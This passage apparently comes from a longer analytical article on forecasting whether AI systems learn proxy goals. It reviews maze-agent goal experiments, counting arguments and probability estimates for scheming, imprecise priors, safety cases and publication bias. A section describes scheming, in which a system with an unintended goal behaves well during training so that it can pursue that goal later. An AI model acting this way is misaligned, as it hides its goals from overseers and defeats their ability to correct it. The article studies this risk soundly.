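Brown and Young studied this second influence directly. They trained agents in small mazes, each containing one rewarded object with a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Twelve agents each learned a single object. The researchers then trained copies of each agent further, each copy on one of eight objects, which produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108.

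Each agent then faced mazes with two objects. The test included a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. The researchers ran 100 episodes per pair for each of the 108 agents, nearly three million in total, and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

Nothing in the training required a consistent choice between two unfamiliar objects, yet the agents mostly made one. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, as in chess ratings, so that the probability of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference in scores:

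$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, including some that trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze. The goals these agents learned are therefore better described as rankings of objects than as "intended" or "proxy".

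Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The agent that learned to reach a red cross later preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent that learned to reach a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

Early goals also lasted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two stages shared a feature, the first stage interfered with later learning. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. A forecaster who looked only at the last stage of training would miss both effects.

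### Simulating the training

To predict such preferences from the training alone, Brown and Young developed a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million network parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training changes them. In a simplified version, the value of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training on an object raises its value V to a fixed target t, and each of its two features absorbs part of the increase according to its *salience* a, or how readily the learner responds to it:

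$$\text{increase in the value of feature } k=\frac{a_k}{a_{\text{colour}}+a_{\text{shape}}}\,(t-V).$$

The next table gives a worked example with invented numbers. Every feature has the same salience, all values start at zero, and the target is 1.

| Training sequence | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
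| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the second row, blue and diamond keep their value because a red cross has neither feature, so training on it doesn't change them. In the third row, the agent already values red when the second stage begins, so the red cross's value starts halfway to its target and "cross" gains only half as much as it would have alone. The last row shows that reversing the order gives different values.

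Fitting the model to observed choices gives saliences of about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds, which explains why red lost to crosses but beat diamonds. The full model also allows training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another. It has 57 adjustable parameters, which all the agents share.

When fitted to all 298 agents, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. When Brown and Young removed the episodes in which the agent reached neither object and compared only the two objects, the figure fell to 79%. Both figures are for agents used in the fit. For new kinds of training, they report a loss, which measures how far the predicted frequencies are from the observed ones and is zero for a perfect prediction.

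| Agents used to fit the model | Agents used to test it | Loss of the model | Loss of giving each outcome equal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the training sequences | The remaining quarter | 0.153 | 0.368 |
| One stage of training | Two stages | 0.185 | 0.378 |
| No unrewarded object in training | An unrewarded object in training | 0.154 | 0.366 |

After seeing only one-stage agents, the model had roughly half the loss of equal guessing on two-stage agents. That is impressive for a method that uses no information about the finished agent, but equal guessing is a weak baseline. A tally would be better represented by the average preferences of all the other agents, and the researchers don't report that comparison. A version of their model that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full one, with a loss of 0.202 on two-stage agents, so order has a real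 but fairly small effect.

The predictor also needs past outcomes. Its 57 parameters come from about 82,000 combinations of an agent and a pair of objects, all in one kind of maze with one network design and one training algorithm. Each agent had a single random seed, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change which object an agent prefers.

Brown and Young hope the approach will help explain systems trained in several stages, such as language models. They did not test the predictor on language models, and the minimax-regret experiments used only maze agents. The saliences could not be reused directly, because a language model has no fixed list of ten colours and shapes. Somebody would first have to identify the features its goals depend on.

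### Features in a pooled model

A forecaster can combine information about training with the record by adding features to the hierarchical model. If x is a feature of setup j, the log-odds of its proxy rate become

$$\log\frac{\theta_j}{1-\theta_j}=b_0+b_1x_j+u_j,\qquad u_j\sim\text{Normal}(0,\tau^2).$$

Here b₁ is the effect of the feature, and u is whatever the feature leaves unexplained. Partial pooling now applies only to u, so the setups no longer have to be exchangeable in every respect.

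As an invented example, let x be the number of tenfold steps by which the share of distinguishing levels exceeds 1%, with b₀ = 0 and b₁ = −2. A typical setup (u = 0) then has a proxy rate of 88% when 0.1% of levels are distinguishing, 50% at 1% and 12% at 10%. If τ is 1.5, setups with 10% distinguishing levels and u within one standard deviation of zero have proxy rates from about 3% to 38%. A remainder of this size is plausible because ordinary training needed about ten times as many distinguishing levels in two of the mazes as in the third.

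This formula fails when the share of distinguishing levels is zero, because zero has no logarithm. The share is zero in several of the documented cases, so an analyst would need a separate yes-or-no feature for them.

The nine cases as originally reported can't support a model with even one feature, because all nine ended in a proxy goal and there is no difference in outcome to explain. Adding the repaired versions of CoinRun and Monster Gridworld provides two intended outcomes. But if a feature is present in exactly those two setups, the best fit to the data gives it an infinitely strong effect, and only the prior on b₁ keeps the estimate finite.

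Suppose instead that the nine cases had mixed outcomes. One yes-or-no feature would divide them into two groups of four or five. Two features would make four groups with about two cases each, and three would make eight groups with about one case each. Nine cases could therefore support only rough estimates of the effects of one or two features.

The danger is greater if the analyst searches for features after seeing the outcomes. A feature assigned to each case by coin flip has a 3.9% chance of matching either the outcomes or their opposites in at least eight of nine cases. Among 20 such features, the chance that at least one does so is 55%. The documented cases differ in task, network, training method, type of proxy and much else, so an analyst could easily find 20 candidates.

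Controlled experiments are a better source for b₁. An analyst could use the maze results to set a prior for the effect of distinguishing levels, then update it with the documented cases. This works only if the effect is similar outside the mazes, so the prior should be wide when the new system is a language model.

### Counting the possible goals

For AI systems much more capable than today's, some people set a prior by argument alone. A *counting argument* starts from the observation that many goals would lead a system to behave well in training, but few of them are what the designers intended. If training is about equally likely to produce any of these goals, an unintended goal is much more probable than an intended one. With one intended goal and 999 others, the probability of an unintended goal would be 99.9%.

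The argument is most common in discussions of *scheming*, also called *deceptive alignment*. A scheming system has an unintended goal, understands that it is in training, and behaves well so that it can pursue that goal later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this, such as making paperclips or collecting stamps, so schemers appear to far outnumber systems that behave well because they have the intended goal.

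Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, object that the same reasoning would imply that machine learning is impossible. Suppose a network has learned to sort pictures into cats and dogs and is given 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label them, and only one is entirely right. If every labelling were equally likely, we would expect about 50 correct labels, but trained networks often do far better. Learning algorithms strongly favour some solutions over others, so the number of bad solutions is weak evidence of how often training finds one.

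They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which also made Laplace's estimate depend on how an analyst divided the outcomes. Goals are even harder to divide. "Make paperclips" could be one goal or a million, depending on whether the size and colour of the paperclips count. Bertrand's paradox is a similar problem in geometry. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on how one picks the chord.

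One reply is to count settings of the network's parameters instead of descriptions of goals. A computer stores each parameter with a fixed number of bits, so the number of possible settings is finite. Defenders of the argument expect that only a tiny fraction of the settings that produce a very capable system would give it goals people would like. They add that nearly any other way of sampling goals would give a similar answer unless it was designed to favor friendly goals.

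This removes some of the arbitrariness, but training doesn't pick settings at random. Perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would also produce legs. Yet legs are common in clever animals because evolution favours them. Counting network settings would likewise be informative only if we knew how strongly training favours each kind of goal.

More cautious defenders accept this and treat the count as a weak starting point that details of training can overturn. That seems to be the most the argument can support. The theorem about ordinary training has the same gap, since it shows that training could stop at a proxy policy but not how often it would. In the mazes, Brown and Young could measure the salience of features, which counting leaves out, and the strongest feature had more than five times the salience of the weakest. Nobody has a comparable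 measurement for the possible goals of a very capable system.

### From less than 1% to about 25%

Arguments of this kind can give very different probabilities of scheming. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a subjective probability of about 25%, assuming that developers use standard methods to train a system that pursues goals and is sophisticated enough to scheme. A rival argument gives a probability below 1% for deceptive alignment in transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on a very large scale.

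The case for the lower figure depends on the order in which abilities develop. Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, which should teach it what people mean by following instructions and behaving ethically. On this argument, the first stage gives it neither long-term goals nor an awareness of being in training. Neither helps a model deceive without the other, so an algorithm that makes only small, immediate improvements would not favor developing either one first.

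Later training rewards the model for doing what people want. If it has an unintended goal that leads to worse behaviour, training should push it towards the intended goal, which it already understands. For the model to become deceptive, a long-term goal would have to form before this correction.

The mechanism is plausible, but putting the probability of deception below 1% requires great confidence in it. Suppose the argument has three essential steps, and someone gives each an independent 90% chance of being right. The chance that at least one step is wrong is then 27%. To keep the overall probability of deception below 1%, they would have to believe that deception is less than 4% likely if a step fails.

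A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and 1% is odds of 1 to 99, so the odds differ by a factor of at least 33. Some of the gap may come from the different conditions the two estimates assume. If only half of transformative systems met Carlsmith's conditions and the rest never schemed, his 25% would become 12.5% overall, still more than 12 times the lower estimate. Neither figure comes from a count of systems, so there is no track record to show whose judgement is better calibrated.

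A low estimate for scheming also barely limits the proxy rate. A schemer has an unintended goal by definition, but a system can pursue a proxy without deceiving anyone, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. Someone could assign a probability of 1% to scheming and 90% to a proxy goal without contradiction.

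## Reporting a range because no single prior is justified

Like the estimates of scheming, a tally of a few cases depends partly on judgement. For nine proxy outcomes in nine cases, different priors gave answers from 0.83 to 0.992. Someone who reports only 0.91 has picked one of these priors, and a reader who sees only that number can't tell that a choice was made. The choice matters far more with nine cases than it would with a thousand. Some statisticians and philosophers therefore keep a *set of priors* and report the lowest and highest probabilities it gives.

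In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. There are no useful statistics about such bags and no symmetry to appeal to, so 54% seems no better founded than 18% or 91% as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Many people would rather give a range, such as 10% to 80%, although Elga goes on to reject this solution. A maze agent, an arithmetic prompt and a chatbot that advises shoplifters are not a much better sample of AI systems than the three objects are of the bag's contents.

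The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reviews another argument, that being undecided differs from thinking two options equally good. If a developer values deploying a system and withholding it equally, a one-dollar bonus for deploying should lead them to deploy. A developer who can't tell which is better would probably ignore the dollar. A single probability, combined with fixed values for the outcomes, can't represent the second developer's indecision.

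### The imprecise Dirichlet model

The best-known model of this kind is the statistician Peter Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model*. (The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution to more than two kinds of outcome.) In *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, Walley considers a closed bag of marbles whose possible colours nobody knows, and asks for predictions that don't depend on how anyone lists the colours. His model builds on the formula (s + a)/(n + a + b), where a and b are the numbers of imaginary cases with and without a proxy goal. Laplace's rule sets both to one, but Walley fixes only their total, the *caution constant* S, and allows every way of dividing it between a and b.

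Let t be the prior probability of a proxy goal, so that a = St and b = S(1 − t). The set contains one prior for every t between 0 and 1. After s proxy outcomes in n cases, the prior with a given t puts the probability of a proxy in the next case at (s + St)/(n + S). This rises steadily with t, so the extremes lie at the two ends:

$$\frac{s}{n+S}\ \le\ P(\text{next is a proxy})\ \le\ \frac{s+S}{n+S}.$$

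The range is what the analyst would get by adding S cases whose outcomes are unknown. The lower limit assumes that none of them ended in a proxy, and the upper limit assumes that all of them did.

| Record | S = 1 | S = 2 | S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cases | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 9 proxies in 9 cases | 0.90 to 1 | 0.82 to 1 | 0.47 to 1 |
| 9 proxies in 11 cases | 0.75 to 0.83 | 0.69 to 0.85 | 0.43 to 0.90 |
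| 100 proxies in 200 cases | 0.498 to 0.502 | 0.495 to 0.505 | 0.48 to 0.52 |

The width of the range is S/(n + S), which starts at 1 and falls to one half after S cases. Laplace's rule gives one half both with no cases and with 100 proxies in 200 cases, although we would know much more in the second situation. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, counts this as a defect of single priors. With S = 2, the range narrows from the whole scale with no cases to about one percentage point with 200.

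The model's range also does not depend on how an analyst divides the outcomes, whereas the estimate from Laplace's rule does. For the nine cases, the range for S = 2 is 0.82 to 1 whether there are two outcomes, three or five, because the set of priors includes every way of sharing out the two imaginary cases among the outcomes.

The analyst still has to choose S. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) reports that Walley suggests a value between 1 and 2. One reason, according to Bernard, is that the limits for S = 1 match confidence limits that statisticians had derived without a prior. With S = 2 and two outcomes, the set includes Laplace's prior, and its range for nine out of nine covers every estimate that the rule of succession gave except the 53% of someone who began with one imaginary proxy and nine imaginary intended outcomes. Including that person's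 prior in the set would require S = 10. A published range should come with its S, because changing S from 1 to 10 moves the lower limit from 0.90 to 0.47.

The ranges are much wider for predictions about several systems. If all nine observed cases ended in proxy goals, then with S = 2 the probability that the next ten all do too can be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.

### What the range leaves out

All of these limits come from varying the prior. The calculation takes the nine cases as a fair sample from the population that the next system belongs to, so the range is too narrow if the cases are biased or irrelevant. Nine published failures give 0.82 to 1 whether researchers had tried nine setups or nine hundred. Merely adding the repaired versions of CoinRun and Monster Gridworld changes the range to 0.69 to 0.85, which barely overlaps with the original. (A range can also vary the assumptions about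 selection and relevance, as the sensitivity analysis below does.)

Walley showed that cases can't narrow the range if we begin with every possible prior. The full set includes a prior that puts all its probability on θ, the proxy rate, being 1%, and another that puts it all on 99%. Bayes' theorem can't change either of them, so the range stays as wide as it began, however many cases arrive. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, connects this problem of *belief inertia* to a common motivation for using sets, the wish to include every opinion compatible with the evidence. The imprecise Dirichlet model avoids the problem by fixing S, which excludes priors that would need an enormous number of cases to change.

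*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) proves that the range may never narrow if observers sometimes mistake one outcome for another. If every outcome has some chance, however small, of being misread as any other, the range for the next case stays at 0 to 1 after any amount of data.

Suppose researchers misclassify a goal 1% of the time. A prior with t very close to zero puts nearly all its weight on proxy rates close to zero. If observation were perfect, even one proxy would rule out a rate of exactly zero and raise the estimate. With errors, a rate of zero could produce nine reported proxies through nine mistakes, with probability 0.01⁹, or 10⁻¹⁸. If t is small enough, every other explanation is even less probable.

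Goal outcomes are open to this kind of error, as the doubtful InstructGPT case shows. But the priors that keep the range from narrowing here give a proxy goal a probability below about one in 10¹⁷ before the first case. Nobody has grounds for that much confidence, so an analyst can reasonably exclude those priors. With S = 2 and perfect observation, restricting t to between 0.1 and 0.9 changes the range for nine out of nine only from 0.82–1 to 0.84–0.98. The analyst can then no longer claim to have started from complete ignorance. Piatti and colleagues reach much the same conclusion and suggest that researchers study models of beliefs that are weak but stronger than near-ignorance.

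### Robust Bayesian analysis

The imprecise Dirichlet model is one example of *robust Bayesian analysis*, in which an analyst chooses a set of priors that seem defensible, applies Bayes' theorem to each, and reports the smallest and largest resulting values of the quantity of interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion and update it separately. The priors can come from any family, and the analyst can also vary the model of the data.

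A set of priors can include real knowledge. For example, before seeing any cases, a forecaster might put t between 0.1 and 0.3 and give this opinion the weight of 1 to 10 imaginary cases. If two of the next nine cases end in proxies, close to what the forecaster expected, the range becomes 0.16 to 0.26. If all nine do, it becomes 0.53 to 0.93, about four times as wide, because the answer now depends heavily on how much the forecaster trusted the earlier opinion.

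*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) calls this *prior-data conflict* and recommends an interval for S partly because the interval makes the conflict visible. The paper is about failures in which a single cause disables several components. It also finds that estimates with S = 2 react too fast to data when one kind of outcome has never occurred. This applies to the nine cases, since none of them ended in the intended goal. With S = 2, the probability of anything other than a proxy is at most 2/11, or 18%.

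### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Software engineers face a related problem when they must show that a system almost never fails. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a few beliefs about the failure rate, then calculates which prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the system.

For example, suppose a developer needs to show that at most 10% of the systems from a certain setup have a proxy goal. From earlier work, they are 80% confident that the rate is no more than 5%, and they state nothing else. They then train 40 systems in the setup and find the intended goal in all of them. The worst prior puts its 80% at exactly 5%, where 40 clean results are least likely among the rates the developer hoped for. It puts the other 20% just above 10%, where they are most likely among the unacceptable rates. The confidence that the rate is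 at most 10% is then

$$\frac{0.8\times0.95^{40}}{0.8\times0.95^{40}+0.2\times0.90^{40}}\approx0.97.$$

Any other prior that fits the stated belief gives at least 97%. If the developer needs 95%, 29 clean systems are enough.

A single proxy among the 40 reduces the guaranteed confidence to 0%. The developer never ruled out a rate of exactly zero, so the worst prior now puts its 80% there. One proxy makes that rate impossible and leaves only unacceptable rates. If the developer can also justify the belief that the rate is at least 0.1%, the guaranteed confidence is 70%. A developer might easily not think to state this modest extra belief until something had gone wrong.

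*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies the method to a safety monitor in a self-driving car, using invented figures. The monitor checks each planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. The assessor starts out 90% confident that the chance of failure per decision is below about one in nine billion, and wants to reach 95% confidence in some upper limit on that chance.

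Whether the records distinguish the two kinds of failure matters only once the monitor fails. Suppose it fails once after about 900 billion clean decisions. An assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred, and who believes that each kind has some minimum probability, needs about ten trillion more clean decisions to return to 95% confidence. If the same assessor doesn't know the kind, roughly ten billion are enough. An assessor who knows the kind but has set a minimum only for the two kinds combined can never return to 95%, for the same reason that the developer's confidence fell to zero.

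So poorer records can produce a more favourable verdict, even from a method designed to be cautious. The guarantee holds for every prior that fits the stated beliefs, but only under the data and statistical model the assessor used. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the result for every possible mix of failure types and taking the lowest. A developer who records only that some systems "went wrong", without noting which proxies they had learned, could make the same mistake.

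They also drop the assumption that successive decisions are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, the guaranteed confidence rises at first with the number of clean decisions, then eventually falls towards zero. Unreliable software can go a long time without a failure if the driving is easy. Repeated tests of a trained system on similar tasks have the same weakness.

### Confidence in safety cases

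A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines one about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The case's main claim, that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, is supported by two narrower claims, one about conventional attacks and one about novel attacks. Further arguments and evidence support those two claims.

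Barrett and colleagues assign a probability to each component and combine them, either by multiplying the probabilities or by adding up the doubts. For a fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold, both methods required 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% overall. The researchers doubt that anyone could be that confident in claims about uncertain future events. They also tested getting the component probabilities from a panel of language models, which makes the process easier to repeat. They recommend that outside reviewers look for flaws in the argument.

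If each component's probability is between 95% and 99.5%, their product is between 70% and 97%. The 95% target falls inside that range, so the decision would depend on which end of the range people believed.

The safety case that Barrett and colleagues study rests on the system being unable to do the harm, so its goal hardly matters. Other safety cases rest on a capable system being trustworthy, and these need a claim about its goal. Suppose that claim must also reach 99.3%, and that every system without a proxy goal has the intended one. If the prior probability of a proxy goal is 0.91, the developer needs test results about 1,400 times as probable under the intended goal as under the proxy. A prior of 0.82 lowers that factor to about 640, and with a prior of 1 no test result is enough. The test in the first section, which 95% of systems with the intended goal pass and 30% of systems with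 a proxy goal pass, gives a factor of about 3.2. Six passes would be enough for a prior of 0.82 and seven for 0.91, but only if the tests were independent, and a system whose proxy gets it through one test may well pass the next for the same reason.

### When a result widens the range

New evidence can widen a range of probabilities whatever the evidence turns out to be, an effect philosophers call *dilation*. Suppose a developer puts the probability of a proxy goal at exactly one half. A colleague has built a detector with a light that comes on for one kind of goal and stays off for the other, but nobody remembers which kind turns it on. The developer has no idea how probable either wiring is, so they allow every probability w that the light signals a proxy goal.

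The probability of a proxy becomes w if the light comes on and 1 − w if it stays off. Either way, the estimate widens from exactly one half to the full range from 0 to 1. Critics find this absurd, because the developer knows in advance that looking at the light will leave them more uncertain, and might even pay not to look.

Defenders can answer that the exact probability of one half never described the developer's whole opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the range for a single statement leaves out information about the set of priors behind it. In this example, the priors agreed about the goal but disagreed about how the light was related to it, which mattered only once the developer looked at the light. This explains why the range widened, but it doesn't make the result more useful. The developer should find out how the detector works before using its output.

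### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection is about choices. Suppose someone's probability for a statement H, such as "the next system has a proxy goal", is the range from 10% to 80%. They care only about money and know they will be offered two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees a $5 gain, so refusing both is plainly a mistake.

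With a single probability p, the expected value of Bet A is 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive if p is below 60%. The expected value of Bet B is 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive if p is above 40%. At least one of the bets therefore has a positive expected value at every p. With the range, each bet has a positive expected value under some of the priors and a negative one under others. A rule that makes such bets optional allows the person to refuse A and then refuse B, even though taking both guarantees $5. Elga notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi, whose rule permits this, accepts the consequence.

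One could avoid this problem by betting according to the middle of the range, here 45%. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of using a range, because evidence too vague to support a probability of exactly 45% is also too vague to make a $100 ticket on H worth exactly $45.

The better-known alternative is to choose the option with the best worst-case expected value. This rule also fails if the person applies it to each bet separately. They refuse both, because Bet A is worth −$5 at p = 80% and Bet B is worth −$7.50 at p = 10%. But they know about both offers from the start, so they can compare whole plans. Accepting both is best because it gives $5 whatever happens, while refusing both gives $0 and accepting only one has a negative worst-case expected value.

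The person doesn't need unusual willpower to carry out this plan. Once they have accepted A, stopping there could leave them with an expected loss of $5, while adding B guarantees a gain of $5. The rule works as long as they include A when they evaluate B.

*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues more generally that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people who use ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud, 2013) also presents a rule that passes Elga's test, but then constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to resolve. The two bets therefore don't refute the use of ranges, though they rule out careless ways of acting on them.

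Even if Elga is right, an analyst can publish a range. He requires each perfectly rational person to have a precise probability, but he doesn't require people with the same evidence to have the same one. The range can represent the probabilities reasonable people might hold, and the decision-maker has to settle on one.

The worst-case rule also fits a common preference that no single prior can explain. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more probable than blue, and the second implies the opposite. In the worst case, though, red has a probability of 1/3 and blue has 0, while "blue or yellow" has 2/3 and "red or yellow" has 1/3. (Some experiments suggest that this pattern is less common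 than people usually assume.)

### Two deployment decisions

Suppose a developer adopts the range 0.69 to 0.85, based on proxy goals in nine of eleven cases with S = 2. The developer has not yet tested the new system, and again treats every system without a proxy goal as having the intended one.

A full public release would earn £10 million if the system has the intended goal and cost £100 million if it has a proxy goal. Release is worthwhile only if the probability of a proxy goal is below 1/11, or about 9%. Every prior in the set gives a far higher probability, and the expected loss is at least £66 million. The developer should therefore withhold the system without spending time arguing about which prior is right.

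A limited release, in which staff check everything the system produces, would earn £4 million if the system has the intended goal and lose £1 million if it has a proxy. The break-even probability of a proxy is now 0.80, which is inside the range. At 0.69 the expected gain is about £540,000, and at 0.85 the expected loss is about £230,000. Laplace's rule gives 0.77 and a small expected gain, so a developer who relied on that number alone would go ahead. Under the worst-case rule the developer would withhold the system, while Levi's basic condition, that an option be best under at least one prior in the set, allows either choice. Here the developer has a good reason to pay for a test before deciding.

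The worst-case rule can also be too cautious to be useful. With the original range of 0.82 to 1, an analyst following the rule would treat a proxy goal as certain and reject the limited release even if the possible gain were £4 billion and the possible loss £1. An analyst using the rule should therefore exclude priors that make a proxy goal almost certain, and justify the cutoff.

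## Whether the documented cases represent the next system

However wide the set of priors, the calculations for nine out of nine depend on the cases being a fair sample of the setups the next system might come from. Predicting a goal from the training process largely avoids this assumption. The assumption may be false because researchers tend to publish failures, because the cases come from only two research groups, or because small agents from 2021 and 2022 are a poor guide to current systems. Each problem needs its own correction, and each correction lowers the 0.91 from Laplace's rule.

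### Failure as a condition for inclusion

Shah and colleagues list three conditions that their examples meet. The model must behave well in training but badly in the new setting, keep visible skills there, and do nearly as well as possible at some non-trivial task, so that one can credit it with a goal. A system that pursued the intended goal in the new setting would not have met the first condition, so all five cases were bound to be failures of some kind. Another researcher alerted Shah and colleagues to the agent that followed its partner. They say they designed many of the other examples to display the problem, and that these examples reveal little about how often it occurs.

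A simple model measures the effect of this selection. Let the *selection ratio* r be how many times more likely a proxy outcome is to be published than an intended one, and ignore other outcomes. If the true proxy rate is θ, the probability that a published case shows a proxy is

$$q(\theta)=\frac{r\theta}{r\theta+1-\theta}.$$

For example, if half of all setups end in a proxy and r is 10, then 91% of published cases show one.

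To predict the next system's goal, we start from a uniform prior on θ and update on nine published proxies in nine published cases. The next system has not passed through the publication filter, so the quantity to average is θ, not q:

$$P(\text{next is a proxy})=\frac{\int_0^1 \theta\,q(\theta)^9\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 q(\theta)^9\,d\theta}.$$

When r is 1, q equals θ and the formula gives 10/11, as Laplace's rule does. When r is 10, the numerator is about 0.314 and the denominator about 0.435, which gives 0.72. As r grows without limit, q approaches 1 for every θ above zero. Nine published proxies then become equally probable under all of these rates, so the answer approaches its prior value of one half.

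| Selection ratio r | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next system has a proxy goal | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

With r = 10, the next *published* case still has a 95% chance of showing a proxy. The prediction of 0.91 would therefore fit later papers about goal misgeneralization well, even if it were far too high for the next system.

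The cases can't reveal r by themselves. In terms of odds, the model says

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=r\cdot\frac{\theta}{1-\theta},$$

so published outcomes give information only about the product of r and the true odds. If 90% of a thousand published cases showed a proxy, the true rate could be 90% with no selection or 47% with r = 10. More cases of the same kind would not distinguish the two.

### Estimates of the selection ratio in medicine

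Medical researchers have better information because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a fuller record of drug trials than the journals do. Drug companies that want approval must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to it, including the failures. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared these files with the journals for four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials were published in a way that agreed with the FDA's verdict, but only 7 of the 15 negative trials were, which makes r about 2.1.

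One of the four drugs, vilazodone, shows how misleading a short list can be. Both of its published trials were positive, but the FDA files contained five more that were negative and unpublished. Laplace's rule gives the next trial a 75% chance of success based on the published trials and 33% based on all seven.

Selection used to be stronger. Only 11% of negative trials of older antidepressants were published in agreement with the FDA's verdict. If nearly all the positive trials were, r was about 9. *Extent of publication bias in different categories of research cohorts* reports a milder effect in four groups of studies that researchers followed from the start. Statistically significant results had 2.4 times the odds of being published. Because r is a ratio of probabilities, not odds, it must be smaller than 2.4.

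Some psychology journals accept *Registered Reports*, which they agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 Registered Reports, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary articles. If selective publication explained the whole difference, r would be about 31. But researchers may also choose riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports, or reanalyse data for ordinary articles until something looks significant, so 31 is probably too high.

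Where no regulator holds the full record, statisticians use *selection models*, which estimate the missing studies from the pattern of published ones. Kicinski (2013), in *Publication Bias in Recent Meta-Analyses*, fitted such a model to 49 large meta-analyses, each combining at least 30 results. The estimated ratio was above 1 in 42 of them, above 2 in 16 and above 5 in four. In two meta-analyses about pain from an anaesthetic injection, the ranges for the ratio were roughly 2 to 61 and 2 to 141. Kicinski also tested the model on simulated data with a true ratio of 10, and its estimates were off by between 4 and 9 on average, depending on the scenario. Even this accuracy depends on having dozens of measured effects and assuming a shape for their true distribution, which nine identical yes-or-no outcomes do not allow.

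A ratio between 2 and 10 would therefore be unremarkable in medicine, and it would put the probability for the next system between 0.86 and 0.72. The goal cases were probably selected more heavily than medical trials are. Journals can still publish a negative antidepressant trial, but a paper about agents that misbehave would not include a well-behaved one.

The filter can also favor intended outcomes, because a company that finds a proxy goal in a commercial product may prefer to fix it quietly. If intended outcomes were twice as likely to be published as proxies, r would be one half and nine proxies out of nine would give about 0.95. This may matter for future records of commercial systems, but it doesn't apply to the nine cases, which come from papers written to document the problem.

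### Worst-case bounds

If r is unknown, one can assume the worst. Mathur (2024), in *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis*, reasons that if studies with the favoured result are three times as likely to be published, the analyst should give each of the other published studies three times the weight. If they are infinitely more likely to be published, the other studies should get all the weight, and the analyst discards the favoured ones.

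An effect often remains after this severe correction. A meta-analysis of infants' preference for the way adults talk to babies had 41 favourable results and 71 others. According to *Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference Is Consistent Across Large-scale, Multi-site Replication*, the average effect fell from 0.35 to 0.28 with r = 1.5, to 0.17 with r = 4.7, and to 0.09 in the worst case. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* reports an average fall from 0.39 to 0.17 in 13 other meta-analyses.

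Mathur notes that the method doesn't work if every study has the favoured result, as all nine goal cases do. Adding the repaired versions of CoinRun and Monster Gridworld as successes overcorrects. With r = 10, the formula then gives only 0.39 for the next system, because it counts each published success as evidence of many unpublished ones. But researchers reported these two successes as repairs of published failures, so the successes didn't have to pass the publication filter on their own.

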